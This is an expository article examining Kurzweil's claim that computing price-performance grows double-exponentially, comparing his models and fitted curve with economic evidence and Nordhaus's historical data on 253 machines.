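# Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate of computing is itself growing exponentially

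## What Kurzweil claimed and how it is misquoted

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who built early systems for reading printed text and recognizing speech. Since the 1980s he has also made long-range forecasts about technology. His best-known forecast is that people will merge with artificial intelligence around 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He bases his forecasts on what he named the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology, like biological evolution, speeds up over time because each generation of tools helps people build the next.

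Kurzweil quantified the law for computing by tracking price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. He measured it in calculations per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance rose enormously over the twentieth century, which is not in dispute, but Kurzweil also claims that it doubled in less and less time and that its growth rate rose exponentially.

Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He set out the computing claim at length in the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* and restated it in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

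### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is constant. Something that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten years and 1,024 times as large after twenty.

On an ordinary chart such a curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots up, so its early history is unreadable. A logarithmic chart fixes this because each equal step up its vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

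Growth is superexponential if its doubling time shrinks, which makes its line on a logarithmic plot bend upward. Kurzweil claimed a specific kind, double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks by a constant factor per period. A piecewise exponential can look similar, but it consists of two or more straight stretches, each with its own constant doubling time.

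The difference between exponential and double exponential growth is large. A quantity that doubles once a year for forty years grows about a trillionfold. If its growth rate instead rises exponentially over those forty years, from one doubling a year to two, it goes through nearly 58 doublings and ends up about 200,000 times larger than in the first case.

### The claim in Kurzweil's words

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes plotting 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic chart. The points curved upward instead of forming a straight line, and he concluded that there is "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". Computer speed per unit cost, he wrote, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. A ten-thousandfold gain takes about forty years at the earliest of these rates and a little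 over thirteen at the latest.

Kurzweil attributes ordinary exponential growth to engineers using better computers to design still better ones. He attributes the rise in the growth rate to growing budgets, because cheaper computing attracts more money. As an example, he contrasts the handful of computer projects of the 1940s with an industry whose revenue had passed a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

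Kurzweil's wording changed slightly over the years. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), a short statement for the website Edge, he gave only approximate dates, placing the three-year doubling at the beginning of the century and the two-year doubling "around 1950". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he gave the same three doubling times and defined doubly exponential growth as growth whose exponent "is itself growing exponentially". In the 2001 essay he wrote that "we find" double exponential growth, but in the main text of the 2005 book he wrote, slightly more cautiously, that "we often find" it.

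Three doubling times cannot prove a double exponential, because a piecewise exponential with two kinks would fit them just as well. The claim therefore depends on the pattern of the data points for individual machines between those dates.

### Moore's law

Many readers confuse Kurzweil's claim with Moore's law. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, concerns the number of transistors on an integrated circuit. In the form Kurzweil cites, that number doubles every 24 months. The doubling time is constant, and the law doesn't apply to machines without chips.

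Kurzweil's curve starts with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. He calls a basic way of building computers a paradigm and counts five of them: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off at a limit. By then engineers have another paradigm ready, so price-performance keeps rising. Moore's law describes only the integrated circuit, and Kurzweil treated it as separate from his own law. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019" and that three-dimensional circuits would continue the growth of computing.

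Even so, the confusion has lasted. A 2025 article from the carmaker Porsche compares Kurzweil's chart to the growth curve of Moore's law and says he calls "this" the law of accelerating returns. Fourmilab's review of the 2005 book defines Moore's law as the yearly doubling of computing power at constant cost, which is Kurzweil's figure and not Moore's, but the review describes the growing exponent correctly. A 2009 blog post, *Transcending Moore's Law*, presents the chart as an "abstraction of Moore's Law" but also gets the double exponential right.

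Kurzweil is partly responsible for the misquotation. In *The Singularity*, an interview for Edge, he derived the one-year doubling time from Moore's law. He reasoned that every two years a chip holds twice as many transistors and they run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples, which is one doubling a year. The most recent and steepest part of his curve therefore does rely on Moore's law, but the bend does not, because a constant doubling time cannot produce one.

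### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also made a much broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade. This is a different quantity from price-performance, and its doubling time is about ten times as long. Kurzweil's 2005 book lists the two as separate principles, and lists the second level of exponential growth, which it attributes to information technologies, as another. The 2001 essay separates these ideas less clearly. It adds in passing that the acceleration of overall progress is "itself growing exponentially", which would mean that the ten-year doubling time also gets shorter.

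His most quoted figure comes from this broader claim. He wrote that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate", meaning the rate in roughly 2000. The calculation assumes that the rate of progress doubles at a fixed interval of ten years. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches at its end, the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000 and yields 20 years of progress, the second yields 40, and the tenth yields 10,240. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

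That method overestimates the total because it counts each whole decade at the rate reached only at its end. If the rate grows smoothly from its level in 2000, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) over a hundred years, or (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), about 14,800 years. Counting each decade at its starting rate gives half of Kurzweil's figure.

| Counting rule | Progress in the 20th century | Progress in the 21st century | Calendar time for the first 100 years of progress after 2000 |
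|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start of each decade | 10 years | 10,230 years | 34 years |
| Smooth growth | 14 years | 14,800 years | 30 years |
| Rate at the end of each decade | 20 years | 20,460 years | 25 years |

Kurzweil's other statements suggest that he used end-of-decade rates. In both the essay and the book, he promises a century of progress in 25 calendar years, which is exactly what those rates give (20 + 40 + 5 × 8 = 100). They also match his 2004 and 2005 estimates that the twentieth century was worth about 20 years of progress, although in 2001 he had said 25. But he was not consistent. On the same page of the 2005 book, he expects 20 years of progress by 2014 and another 20 in the seven years after that. End-of-decade rates would give ten years for the first step and five for the second, while smooth growth would give about 12.5 and 6.6, which is closer to what he wrote.

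His comparison between the centuries is the same under every rule. Ten doublings make a factor of 1,024, which is why he says the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth.

The weak point of the 20,000 figure is its unit, years of progress. In *How Much Progress?*, a Princeton CITP blog post, the writer is unsure what Kurzweil means by "progress", assumes that it has to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and concludes that the figure must be "wildly wrong". Kurzweil does offer a rough measure, the time a new technology takes to spread, which was about a century for the printing press and a few years for the World Wide Web. But nobody can add up years of progress from such spreading times, and the 20,000 is best read as a restatement of the assumed doubling every decade.

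People also misquote the figure itself. Summarizing his talk *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation wrote that the next hundred years would bring changes "equivalent to the last 20,000 years". Kurzweil predicted far more than that, 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. If progress doubled every decade through the twentieth century, the rate in 1900 was about a thousandth of the rate in 2000. Even if every earlier year had matched the pace of 1900, the 20,000 years up to 2000 would contain only about 40 years of progress at the 2000 rate, so the misquotation understates Kurzweil's prediction by a factor of about 500.

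### Infinite growth

The word "singularity" is also easy to misunderstand. In mathematics, it can mean a point where a function goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function in Kurzweil's case is "the rate of progress itself".

Kurzweil predicted double exponential growth, which rises faster than any exponential but has a finite value at every date. He did not predict hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. In 2001 he wrote that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and he repeated the point in 2005. He did predict that growth would appear infinitely fast to people with unenhanced brains. He knew of formulas that do reach infinity, but he set them aside in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with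 finite matter and energy.

*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, by the historian Michael Bess, misreads the fourteen years and seven years in the 2005 book as the start of an endless halving: 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. On this reading, after fifteen steps, some 27 years on, the next doubling takes about eight hours, and progress becomes infinite after 28 years. But Kurzweil's fourteen and seven years are the times needed for two equal blocks of progress, each worth 20 years at the year-2000 rate. The rate itself still takes ten years to double. If it grows smoothly, successive blocks take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. They shorten more and more slowly, and their sum has no upper limit, so progress never becomes infinite. The mistake is understandable, because Kurzweil wrote that we will "do the same again in only seven years".

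Bess also has a better objection, that real exponential processes stop. A nuclear chain reaction doubles until it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. Kurzweil's answer in the 2001 essay is that individual paradigms do level off, but new ones replace them, and that computing will not come near the physical limits of matter and energy this century.

A third version of the mistake drew a reply from Kurzweil. His 2005 book contains a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, with years before the present on the horizontal axis and years until the next milestone on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie near a straight line. In September 2005, Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that the line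 cannot be extended this way, because an axis that counts backward from the present cannot show the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had sped up in the past, and added that a double exponential "does not reach a mathematical singularity".

### "Exponential" and "double exponential" in the 2024 book

In that email Kurzweil distinguished exponential from double exponential growth, a distinction others often omit. *Machines of Loving Grace*, for example, describes the law of accelerating returns simply as "an exponential trend in technological progress". By 2024 Kurzweil was describing computing in much the same way.

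In the introduction to his sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the law as the tendency of information technologies to get "exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next". This definition keeps the first level of his old explanation but omits the second, in which growing budgets raise the growth rate. He presents a chart of price-performance from 1939 to 2023 as long-term exponential growth, "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. The phrase "double exponential" does not appear in the introduction or the first chapter. In 2005 he wrote that computing capacity was doubling roughly every year. In the new version of that passage, price-performance doubles "about every sixteen months".

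Simplification might account for some of this. A LessWrong review, *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil* (2024), calls the sequel "a lot less technical" than the 2005 book. But Kurzweil was more definite in a radio interview that June, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He called the chart "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said that computing had made "the same shift in exponential terms every year for 81 years". Taken literally, this means the doubling time has been constant since about 1940. That contradicts his 2001 statement that the doubling time fell from two years to one within the same period, and he did not mention having changed his mind.

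## The mathematical argument for a shrinking doubling time

A small model of how computing improves produces both the straight line that Kurzweil described in 2024 and the upward bend he described in 2001. In the model, the doubling time is constant if the research budget is fixed and shrinks if the budget grows exponentially. Kurzweil published the model in the 2001 essay and revised it in the appendix to the 2005 book.

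### From knowledge to computing power

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil follows two quantities over time. V is computing power in calculations per second per unit of cost, so it is price-performance under another name. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He links them with two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c1·W.
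- Knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c2·V.

Here c1 and c2 are constants. Substituting c1·W for V gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time of ln 2 / (c1·c2).

Kurzweil's data showed a shrinking doubling time, so he added N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that they also grow exponentially: N = c3·e^(c4·t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources times computing power:

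dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W

The solution is W = W0·exp[(c1·c2·c3 / c4)·e^(c4·t)], where W0 is a constant, so W is an exponential of an exponential. The growth rate of W is c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t), which is proportional to N, so the doubling time of computing power halves whenever resources double.

Kurzweil added N to account for a bend he had already seen, so the bend does not confirm the model. But the link between resources and growth is a real prediction, and economists have since collected relevant data.

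Kurzweil's verbal explanation also differs from his equation. He says cheaper computing attracts more money, so N should depend on V, but in the equation N follows a fixed schedule whatever happens to computers. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, asked in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) why resources would not grow along with knowledge. He pointed out that any such feedback makes the model reach infinity at a finite date. If N is proportional to W, for instance, dW/dt becomes proportional to W². Kurzweil rejected infinite growth, so he needs the fixed schedule, even though it conflicts with his explanation of how computing attracts money.

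### The mistake in the 2001 formula

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil starts from the same assumptions but ends with a different formula:

V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so Kurzweil's formula simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). The exponent contains the square of time, so the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, which is incorrect because the growth rate would then have to rise by the same percentage every year.

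Growth is superexponential whether its rate rises linearly or exponentially, and the two cases are hard to tell apart over a single century. Suppose the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. The doubling time in 1950 is then 1.9 years if the growth rate rises linearly and 2.2 years if it rises exponentially. The difference is proportionally much larger by 2100, when the doubling time is eight and a half months in the linear case and a little over four months in the exponential one.

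The mistake is in the algebra, since the essay's own assumptions lead to the solution that Kurzweil printed in 2005. Sandberg repeats it in his retelling of the model, where he also arrives at exp(C·t²) and calls it a double exponential. By contrast, *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of small arms, lists a "quadratic exponential" and Kurzweil's double exponential as separate models.

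### The curve Kurzweil fitted

Both the essay and the appendix also contain a formula that Kurzweil fitted to his data on twentieth-century machines. This one is a true double exponential. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it is:

log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives 10^−5 calculations per second for 1900, or one every 28 hours. It gives about one per second for 1950 and 2.5 billion per second for 2000.

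The doubling time follows from the slope. Differentiating the right-hand side shows that log10(S) rises by 0.0734 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) per year. One doubling raises log10(S) by 0.301. Dividing 0.301 by the slope gives:

doubling time = 4.10 / 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) years

The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.88 in 2026. The growth rate multiplies by 3.4 every century, so it doubles about every 57 years. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the growth rate was "growing slowly, but nonetheless exponentially".

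The formula agrees well with the doubling times he gave in words, except at the end:

| Period | Doubling time Kurzweil stated | Average doubling time from his formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | 2.8 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 1990s | "close to every one year" | 1.3 years |

On the formula, the doubling time does not reach one year until 2015.

Part of the bend may also come from a change of unit. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil notes that his figures for 2000 and later count the simple operations of neural networks, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. If the formula's value for 2000 includes that factor, two of the 14.4 powers of ten gained over the century come from the new unit, not from progress. A new curve drawn without them from the same starting point still bends, but less, with a doubling time of about 1.5 years in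 2000 and a growth rate that doubles every 62 years.

The 57-year doubling time of the growth rate is a problem for this explanation, however. In the model, the growth rate doubles whenever resources do, so the fitted curve implies that resources for computing grew by only 1.2 percent a year, but the computer industry grew far faster. If the curve is right, extra money must have accelerated growth much less than the model implies.

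### What happens if ideas get harder to find

Kurzweil's model assumes that a fixed research budget improves computers by the same percentage every year, however good they already are. Adding one parameter, b, makes it possible to test this:

dV/dt = k·N·V^(1−b)

Here k is a constant. Dividing by V gives the growth rate, G = k·N·V^(−b). If b is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder. Suppose resources N grow at a steady rate g. Then the growth rate changes according to dG/dt = G·(g − b·G), and the outcome depends on b:

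- If b is zero, G itself grows exponentially at rate g. This is Kurzweil's double exponential.
- If b is above zero, G moves toward g/b and stays there. The result is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.
- If b is below zero, G reaches infinity at a finite date.

Lasting double exponential growth therefore requires b to be exactly zero. A small positive b can still produce a long period of shrinking doubling times, because G rises along an S-curve before leveling off. If resources grow by 6.8 percent a year, G takes about 65 years to get from 10 to 90 percent of its final value. So even a clear bend in the twentieth-century data would not show that b is zero or that the bend will continue.

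Kurzweil considered his assumption conservative, arguing that innovations usually multiply each other's effects, as when a better type of circuit and a better processor design each make a computer several times faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec built a rival model on that idea in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computer speed (V), so that V = exp(W). With a constant number of human researchers, computer speed then grows exponentially, but if computers do all the research, it becomes infinite at a finite date.

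Four years later, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity in a finite time. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at speed x², it becomes infinite at time 1. With x^1.1, it becomes infinite at time 10. Any exponent above 1 has this effect. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's answer that an exponent above 1 is "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds". But an exponent of exactly 1 also needs a justification. Kurzweil's argument that innovations multiply each other's effects is a reason to think the exponent is at least 1, but it leaves open whether each innovation takes more work to find than the last.

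The appendix also derives a double exponential without assuming a growing budget. Kurzweil suggests that knowledge has a network effect. If the value of a network to each of its n users is proportional to log n, the value of the whole network is proportional to n·log n, and by analogy he writes dW/dt = W + W·ln W. He gives the solution as exp(e^t), but the correct solution, which Sandberg gives, is exp(e^t − 1), which is still a double exponential. This result is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Sandberg shows that squaring the logarithm makes W become infinite at a finite date, and Kurzweil gives no measurement to show that the logarithm's power should be one.

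### Research effort behind Moore's law

Economists have estimated b for computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher's contribution to percentage growth therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

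If returns had been constant, as Kurzweil's model assumes, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and the doubling time of Moore's law would have dropped from two years to about six weeks. In Kurzweil's own fitted curve, the growth rate rises only 1.7-fold over those 43 years.

Bloom and colleagues put b at about 0.2 for chips, against 3.4 for the US economy as a whole. Computing comes closer to Kurzweil's assumption that b is zero than almost anything else they studied, which helps to explain why it improved so fast. But with b at 0.2 and research effort growing by 6.8 percent a year, the doubling time in the model settles at a constant two years. If effort grew half as fast, it would be four years.

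The size of the effect depends on whose research counts. The most conservative measure in the working paper gives an 8-fold rise in effort, while counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise. Duplication adds uncertainty, because two teams may find the same thing, so twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas. Economists allow for this by raising research effort to a power λ, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out the general equation with both parameters. A λ below 1 could in principle preserve the double exponential, since the growth rate would then rise more slowly than effort while b stayed at zero. But matching Kurzweil's fitted curve would require a λ of about 0.18, and Bloom and colleagues, who test 0.75, consider even 0.5 extreme.

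A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that the result should surprise nobody, because chips had become 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling added 32 million times as much density as the 1970 doubling. This is a fair criticism of treating exponential growth as the default, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, whose model has even faster growth as its default.

Moore's law doesn't cover price or speed, so the 0.2 is only indirect evidence about price-performance. The blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* gives more direct evidence by charting the research spending needed for each doubling of processing power, which has also risen exponentially. The writer attributes a small part of the rise to higher wages and most of it to the difficulty of improving an already very complex technology.

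### The S-curve objection

Kurzweil can answer that all this evidence comes from a single paradigm, the integrated circuit, and that the difficulty resets when engineers move to another. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis doubts that such moves can continue for long. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve, never an exponential one. In a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve, the speed of growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left before the ceiling. Early on, it is almost identical to an exponential. The gap reaches 15 percent only when growth has covered 13 percent of the distance to the ceiling. At that point the process still looks exponential, but it can grow only by a further factor of about seven.

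Modis applied this to Moore's law and expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold from their level around 2012. His evidence for that number is weak, because he forced his curve to level off by the late 2020s and so assumed the ceiling rather than inferring it from the data. His general argument also works only if the ceiling is already known, since the early part of an S-curve fits a very high ceiling about as well as a low one.

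Kurzweil's answer is that a new paradigm takes over from the old one, a process he describes most fully in an essay reprinted in *celebrating* (2020), a selection for the 2005 book's fifteenth anniversary. As a paradigm matures, money goes into research on possible successors, and by the time it nears its limit, a successor is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors were already being sold in portable radios. The 2001 essay lists three-dimensional silicon, nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing as possible successors to flat chips.

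Modis replies that a chain of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and then ended. He also disagrees with Kurzweil that shorter paradigms are a sign of acceleration. In his scheme, the small curves get longer until the large one is half complete, and then they get shorter. Products that change three times as often as before would mean that the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

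Four successful handovers are good evidence that computing can keep growing after a paradigm ends, but much weaker evidence that its doubling time is shrinking. If every paradigm lasts 20 years and improves price-performance a thousandfold, growth is a plain exponential with a doubling time of two years. A double exponential requires each paradigm to be shorter than the last, or to bring a larger gain, by a regular factor. Kurzweil's account of the handovers doesn't explain why that would happen, so his argument still depends on the growing budget.

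Bloom and colleagues also tested whether new fields restore research productivity across the US economy. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. This is stronger evidence against Kurzweil's broad claim about technological progress than against his claim about computing, because the change from tubes to transistors may have made further progress easier again in a way that few other inventions could.

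### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge and complicated theories they need, so progress in understanding it slows. They called this the complexity brake.

They disputed the 2045 date. According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts' summary of the article, they argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must either understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science.

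Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had overestimated the complexity of the brain. He argued that the genome contains far too little information to specify every circuit separately, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. He had made similar points in one of the reprinted essays, where he wrote that the brain "is not of infinite complexity" and that the technology for scanning it is improving exponentially. He also agreed with Allen that hardware alone is not enough for human-level intelligence, having written in 2001 that it is "necessary but not sufficient."

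Most of this exchange is irrelevant to price-performance. The number of calculations that $1,000 buys could double every year even if brain science made no progress, and slow progress in software would delay the Singularity without changing the price of a calculation. AI also didn't have to wait for a theory of the brain, since engineers built the large language models of the 2020s by training them on data. The brake matters for price-performance only as the general claim that progress in a field makes further progress harder. For chip design, this claim means that b is above zero.

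## The record of machines before 2005

Kurzweil's model can produce a shrinking doubling time, but checking whether it actually shrank requires data on the speeds and prices of real machines. His evidence is the chart of 49 machines in his 2001 essay. The Yale economist William Nordhaus later collected data on five times as many, and four researchers at the Santa Fe Institute tested which kind of curve fits such records best.

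### The chart of 49 machines

The machines Kurzweil plotted range from the tabulators of the 1890 census to the personal computer on which he dictated the essay. They also include a relay-based codebreaking machine, the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the transistor computers used in the first space launches. By his count, it took ninety years to reach a million instructions per second per $1,000, and by 2001 the industry was adding another million every day.

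Some of Kurzweil's data came from Moravec, the roboticist with the rival growth model. The source list for the 2005 version of the chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's online list of processors and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec's figures, published in 1998, also inspired Nordhaus's research. In *The Progress of Computing*, a 2002 draft of his study, Nordhaus complained that the figures had little documentation and were partly inaccurate, so he checked them against original sources. Because both records draw on Moravec, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent data sets. Where they differ, Nordhaus's figures are probably better.

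### How the data choices affect the slope

Machines become famous for being first or fast as often as for being good value, and the choice between types of machine can greatly change the slope. In Nordhaus's draft, the representative computer of 1970 ran 1.4 million instructions per second and cost about $790,000 in 1996 dollars. The representative computer of 1980, an early microcomputer, was only about a third as fast but cost $41,000, so price-performance rose sevenfold. A chart that switches from large computers to small ones a few years earlier or later will show a different slope for that decade. Including supercomputers would distort the slope even more. The published version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), compares an IBM supercomputer on sale in 2002 with a Dell personal computer of 2004. The supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per unit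 of speed.

The estimated growth rate also depends on which price is used. In late 2005 a Dell computer cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. The rest paid for drives, ports, software and assembly, which got cheaper more slowly than computing did. The government's price index for personal computers, which adjusts for the quality of such components, implies a doubling time of about 2.4 years between 1990 and 2004. Nordhaus's measure, which is based on speed at set tasks, gives 1.2 years for 1990–2002.

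Speed is the hardest of the three to measure, because the machines did different things. The 1890 tabulator could count about one punched card every two seconds, but it couldn't subtract, multiply or divide. Anyone comparing it with later machines has to decide how much computation counting a card represents. Machines score higher on Moravec's formula if they have fast addition and multiplication, long words and large memories, but doubling the memory adds only one point to a sum of several terms. In a formula Kenneth Knight of RAND developed in the 1960s, memory multiplies the whole score, so growth looks faster when memories are growing quickly.

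Even modern tests give different rates of progress. Nordhaus compared two sets of office-software tests on the same 30 personal computers, all released within eleven months. One set implied a doubling time of 1.8 years and the other 2.9. Eleven months is too short for a precise estimate, but over 1992–2002 one of these tests still gave a doubling time of 1.3 years, compared with 1.1 for Nordhaus's own measure.

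These problems matter less over a century than over a decade. Nordhaus checked his measure by having a 1.7-gigahertz Dell do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took a little over six minutes. On that test it was 470 billion times as fast as a person calculating by hand, compared with the 410 billion he had estimated by chaining together different speed measures. That difference is too small to see on a chart covering a trillionfold gain, but the slope of any single decade is much less certain.

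### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's reply

The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi began with Moore's law, arguing in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that it "never was valid" and that people had kept it alive by changing its meaning and selecting data. In 1965, Moore himself counted the components on the chips with the lowest cost per component and found that the number doubled every year. By 1975 he had switched to the most complex chips, and he expected their doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. Most of the Intel chips he plotted in 1979 had a tenth to a thousandth of the components that his line allowed.

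In 2003 Tuomi criticized Kurzweil's chart. A Stanford conference that year scheduled a debate between them on the law of accelerating returns, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration*. Tuomi disputed Kurzweil's price for the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe. He also objected that the chart included Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never built, and placed it around 1900. He added that the growth of transistor counts had slowed, although Kurzweil claimed that computing was speeding up.

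Kurzweil replied that two doubtful points do not change the trend. This is convincing for the IBM 7090. Even a tenfold error in its price would move one point by one power of ten on a chart that spans more than fourteen, and plenty of other machines from around 1960 also determine the curve there. Babbage's engine is a bigger problem because it is at the beginning of the curve, where data are scarce. Its position on the chart is also a guess, since a machine that nobody built has no price.

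Kurzweil answered the point about transistors by saying that transistor counts do not measure price-performance. He was right, and Nordhaus's data support him, since computer power grew 18 percent a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law would predict. But Kurzweil had used Moore's law to derive the one-year doubling time, so a slowdown in transistor counts is still relevant to his claim.

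He also found a mistake in Tuomi's arithmetic. Tuomi had converted a price fall of 32 percent a year into a doubling time of 30 months, which is the doubling time if computing per dollar rises by 32 percent a year. When the price falls by 32 percent, a dollar buys 1/0.68 = 1.47 times as much computing, a rise of 47 percent. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.47 years, or just under 22 months. This is faster than Tuomi's estimate, but still nearly twice the one-year doubling time that Kurzweil claimed for 2001.

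### Nordhaus's 253 devices

Nordhaus found usable prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He measured how many standard computations each could do per second, using addition speed for the early machines and increasingly complex tests for later ones. To calculate cost, he spread the purchase price over the machine's life and added interest and running costs.

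Nordhaus circulated several versions of his study, and the estimates changed slightly. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, put growth between 1940 and 2001 at 55 percent a year, a doubling time of 1.6 years. The March 2002 draft put it close to 50 percent, or 1.7 years. The doubling time in Kurzweil's fitted formula also averages 1.7 years over the same period, so the two men agree almost exactly about the total gain since 1940.

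They disagree completely about the decades before that. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the whole century before the Second World War, whereas Kurzweil's formula has price-performance rising 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone. Dividing the speed of the representative machines in the 2002 draft by their purchase price shows where the two records part:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000, Nordhaus's machines | Same, Kurzweil's formula |
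|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.034 | 0.00001 |
| 1940 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| 1950 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 1960 | 14 | 32 |
| 1970 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 1980 | 12,000 | 94,000 |
| 1990 | 1.7 million | 11 million |
| 2000 | 740 million | 2.5 billion |

From 1940 to 1970, the price-performance figures from Kurzweil's formula and Nordhaus's estimates never differ by much more than a factor of two. In 1900 they differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and Kurzweil's value is hard to believe. His formula implies that a typical mechanical calculator of 1900, which cost about $5,300 in 1996 dollars, would have needed five hours for one calculation. Nordhaus's estimate of about six seconds fits contemporary evidence much better. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine took a minute and a half to add up a column of figures that took nine minutes by hand.

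Nordhaus warns that his figures from before 1945 may contain large errors. He had reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. But that difference is far too small to close the gap.

Nordhaus's data show nearly flat price-performance up to World War II and then an abrupt break. A statistical test put the most likely date of the break at 1944, although it could not rule out neighboring years. Nordhaus also switched from relying on addition speed to broader measures around 1944, but the switch did not cause the break. Addition speed alone, which he could follow from 1900 to 1978, grew at almost the same rate as his full measure.

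Computing's doubling time shrank over the twentieth century, and by more than Kurzweil claimed. But most of the change came in one jump, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators, whereas double exponential growth would have shortened the doubling time gradually.

### Growth after 1945

Whether growth kept speeding up is therefore a question about the years after 1945. Nordhaus estimated a separate rate for each decade, and dividing ln 2 by his logarithmic rates gives the doubling times:

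| Period | Doubling time, Nordhaus (2007) | Average doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
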